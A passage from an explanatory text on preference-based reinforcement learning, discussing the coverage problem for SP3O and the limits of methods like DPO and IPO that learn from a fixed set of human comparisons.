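
Coverage remains a problem too. SP3O's derivation requires the policy that produced the clips to give some probability to every action the improved policy may take. In practice, the action must also appear in a clip before anyone can favour it, as with the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons face a stricter limit, because their agents cannot show people anything new. In two simple environments, Agnihotri and colleagues' algorithm, which kept collecting comparisons, outperformed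 DPO and IPO, which train a policy directly on old ones. The worst-case limit proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* applies to methods that use a fixed set of comparisons, with or without a reward model.
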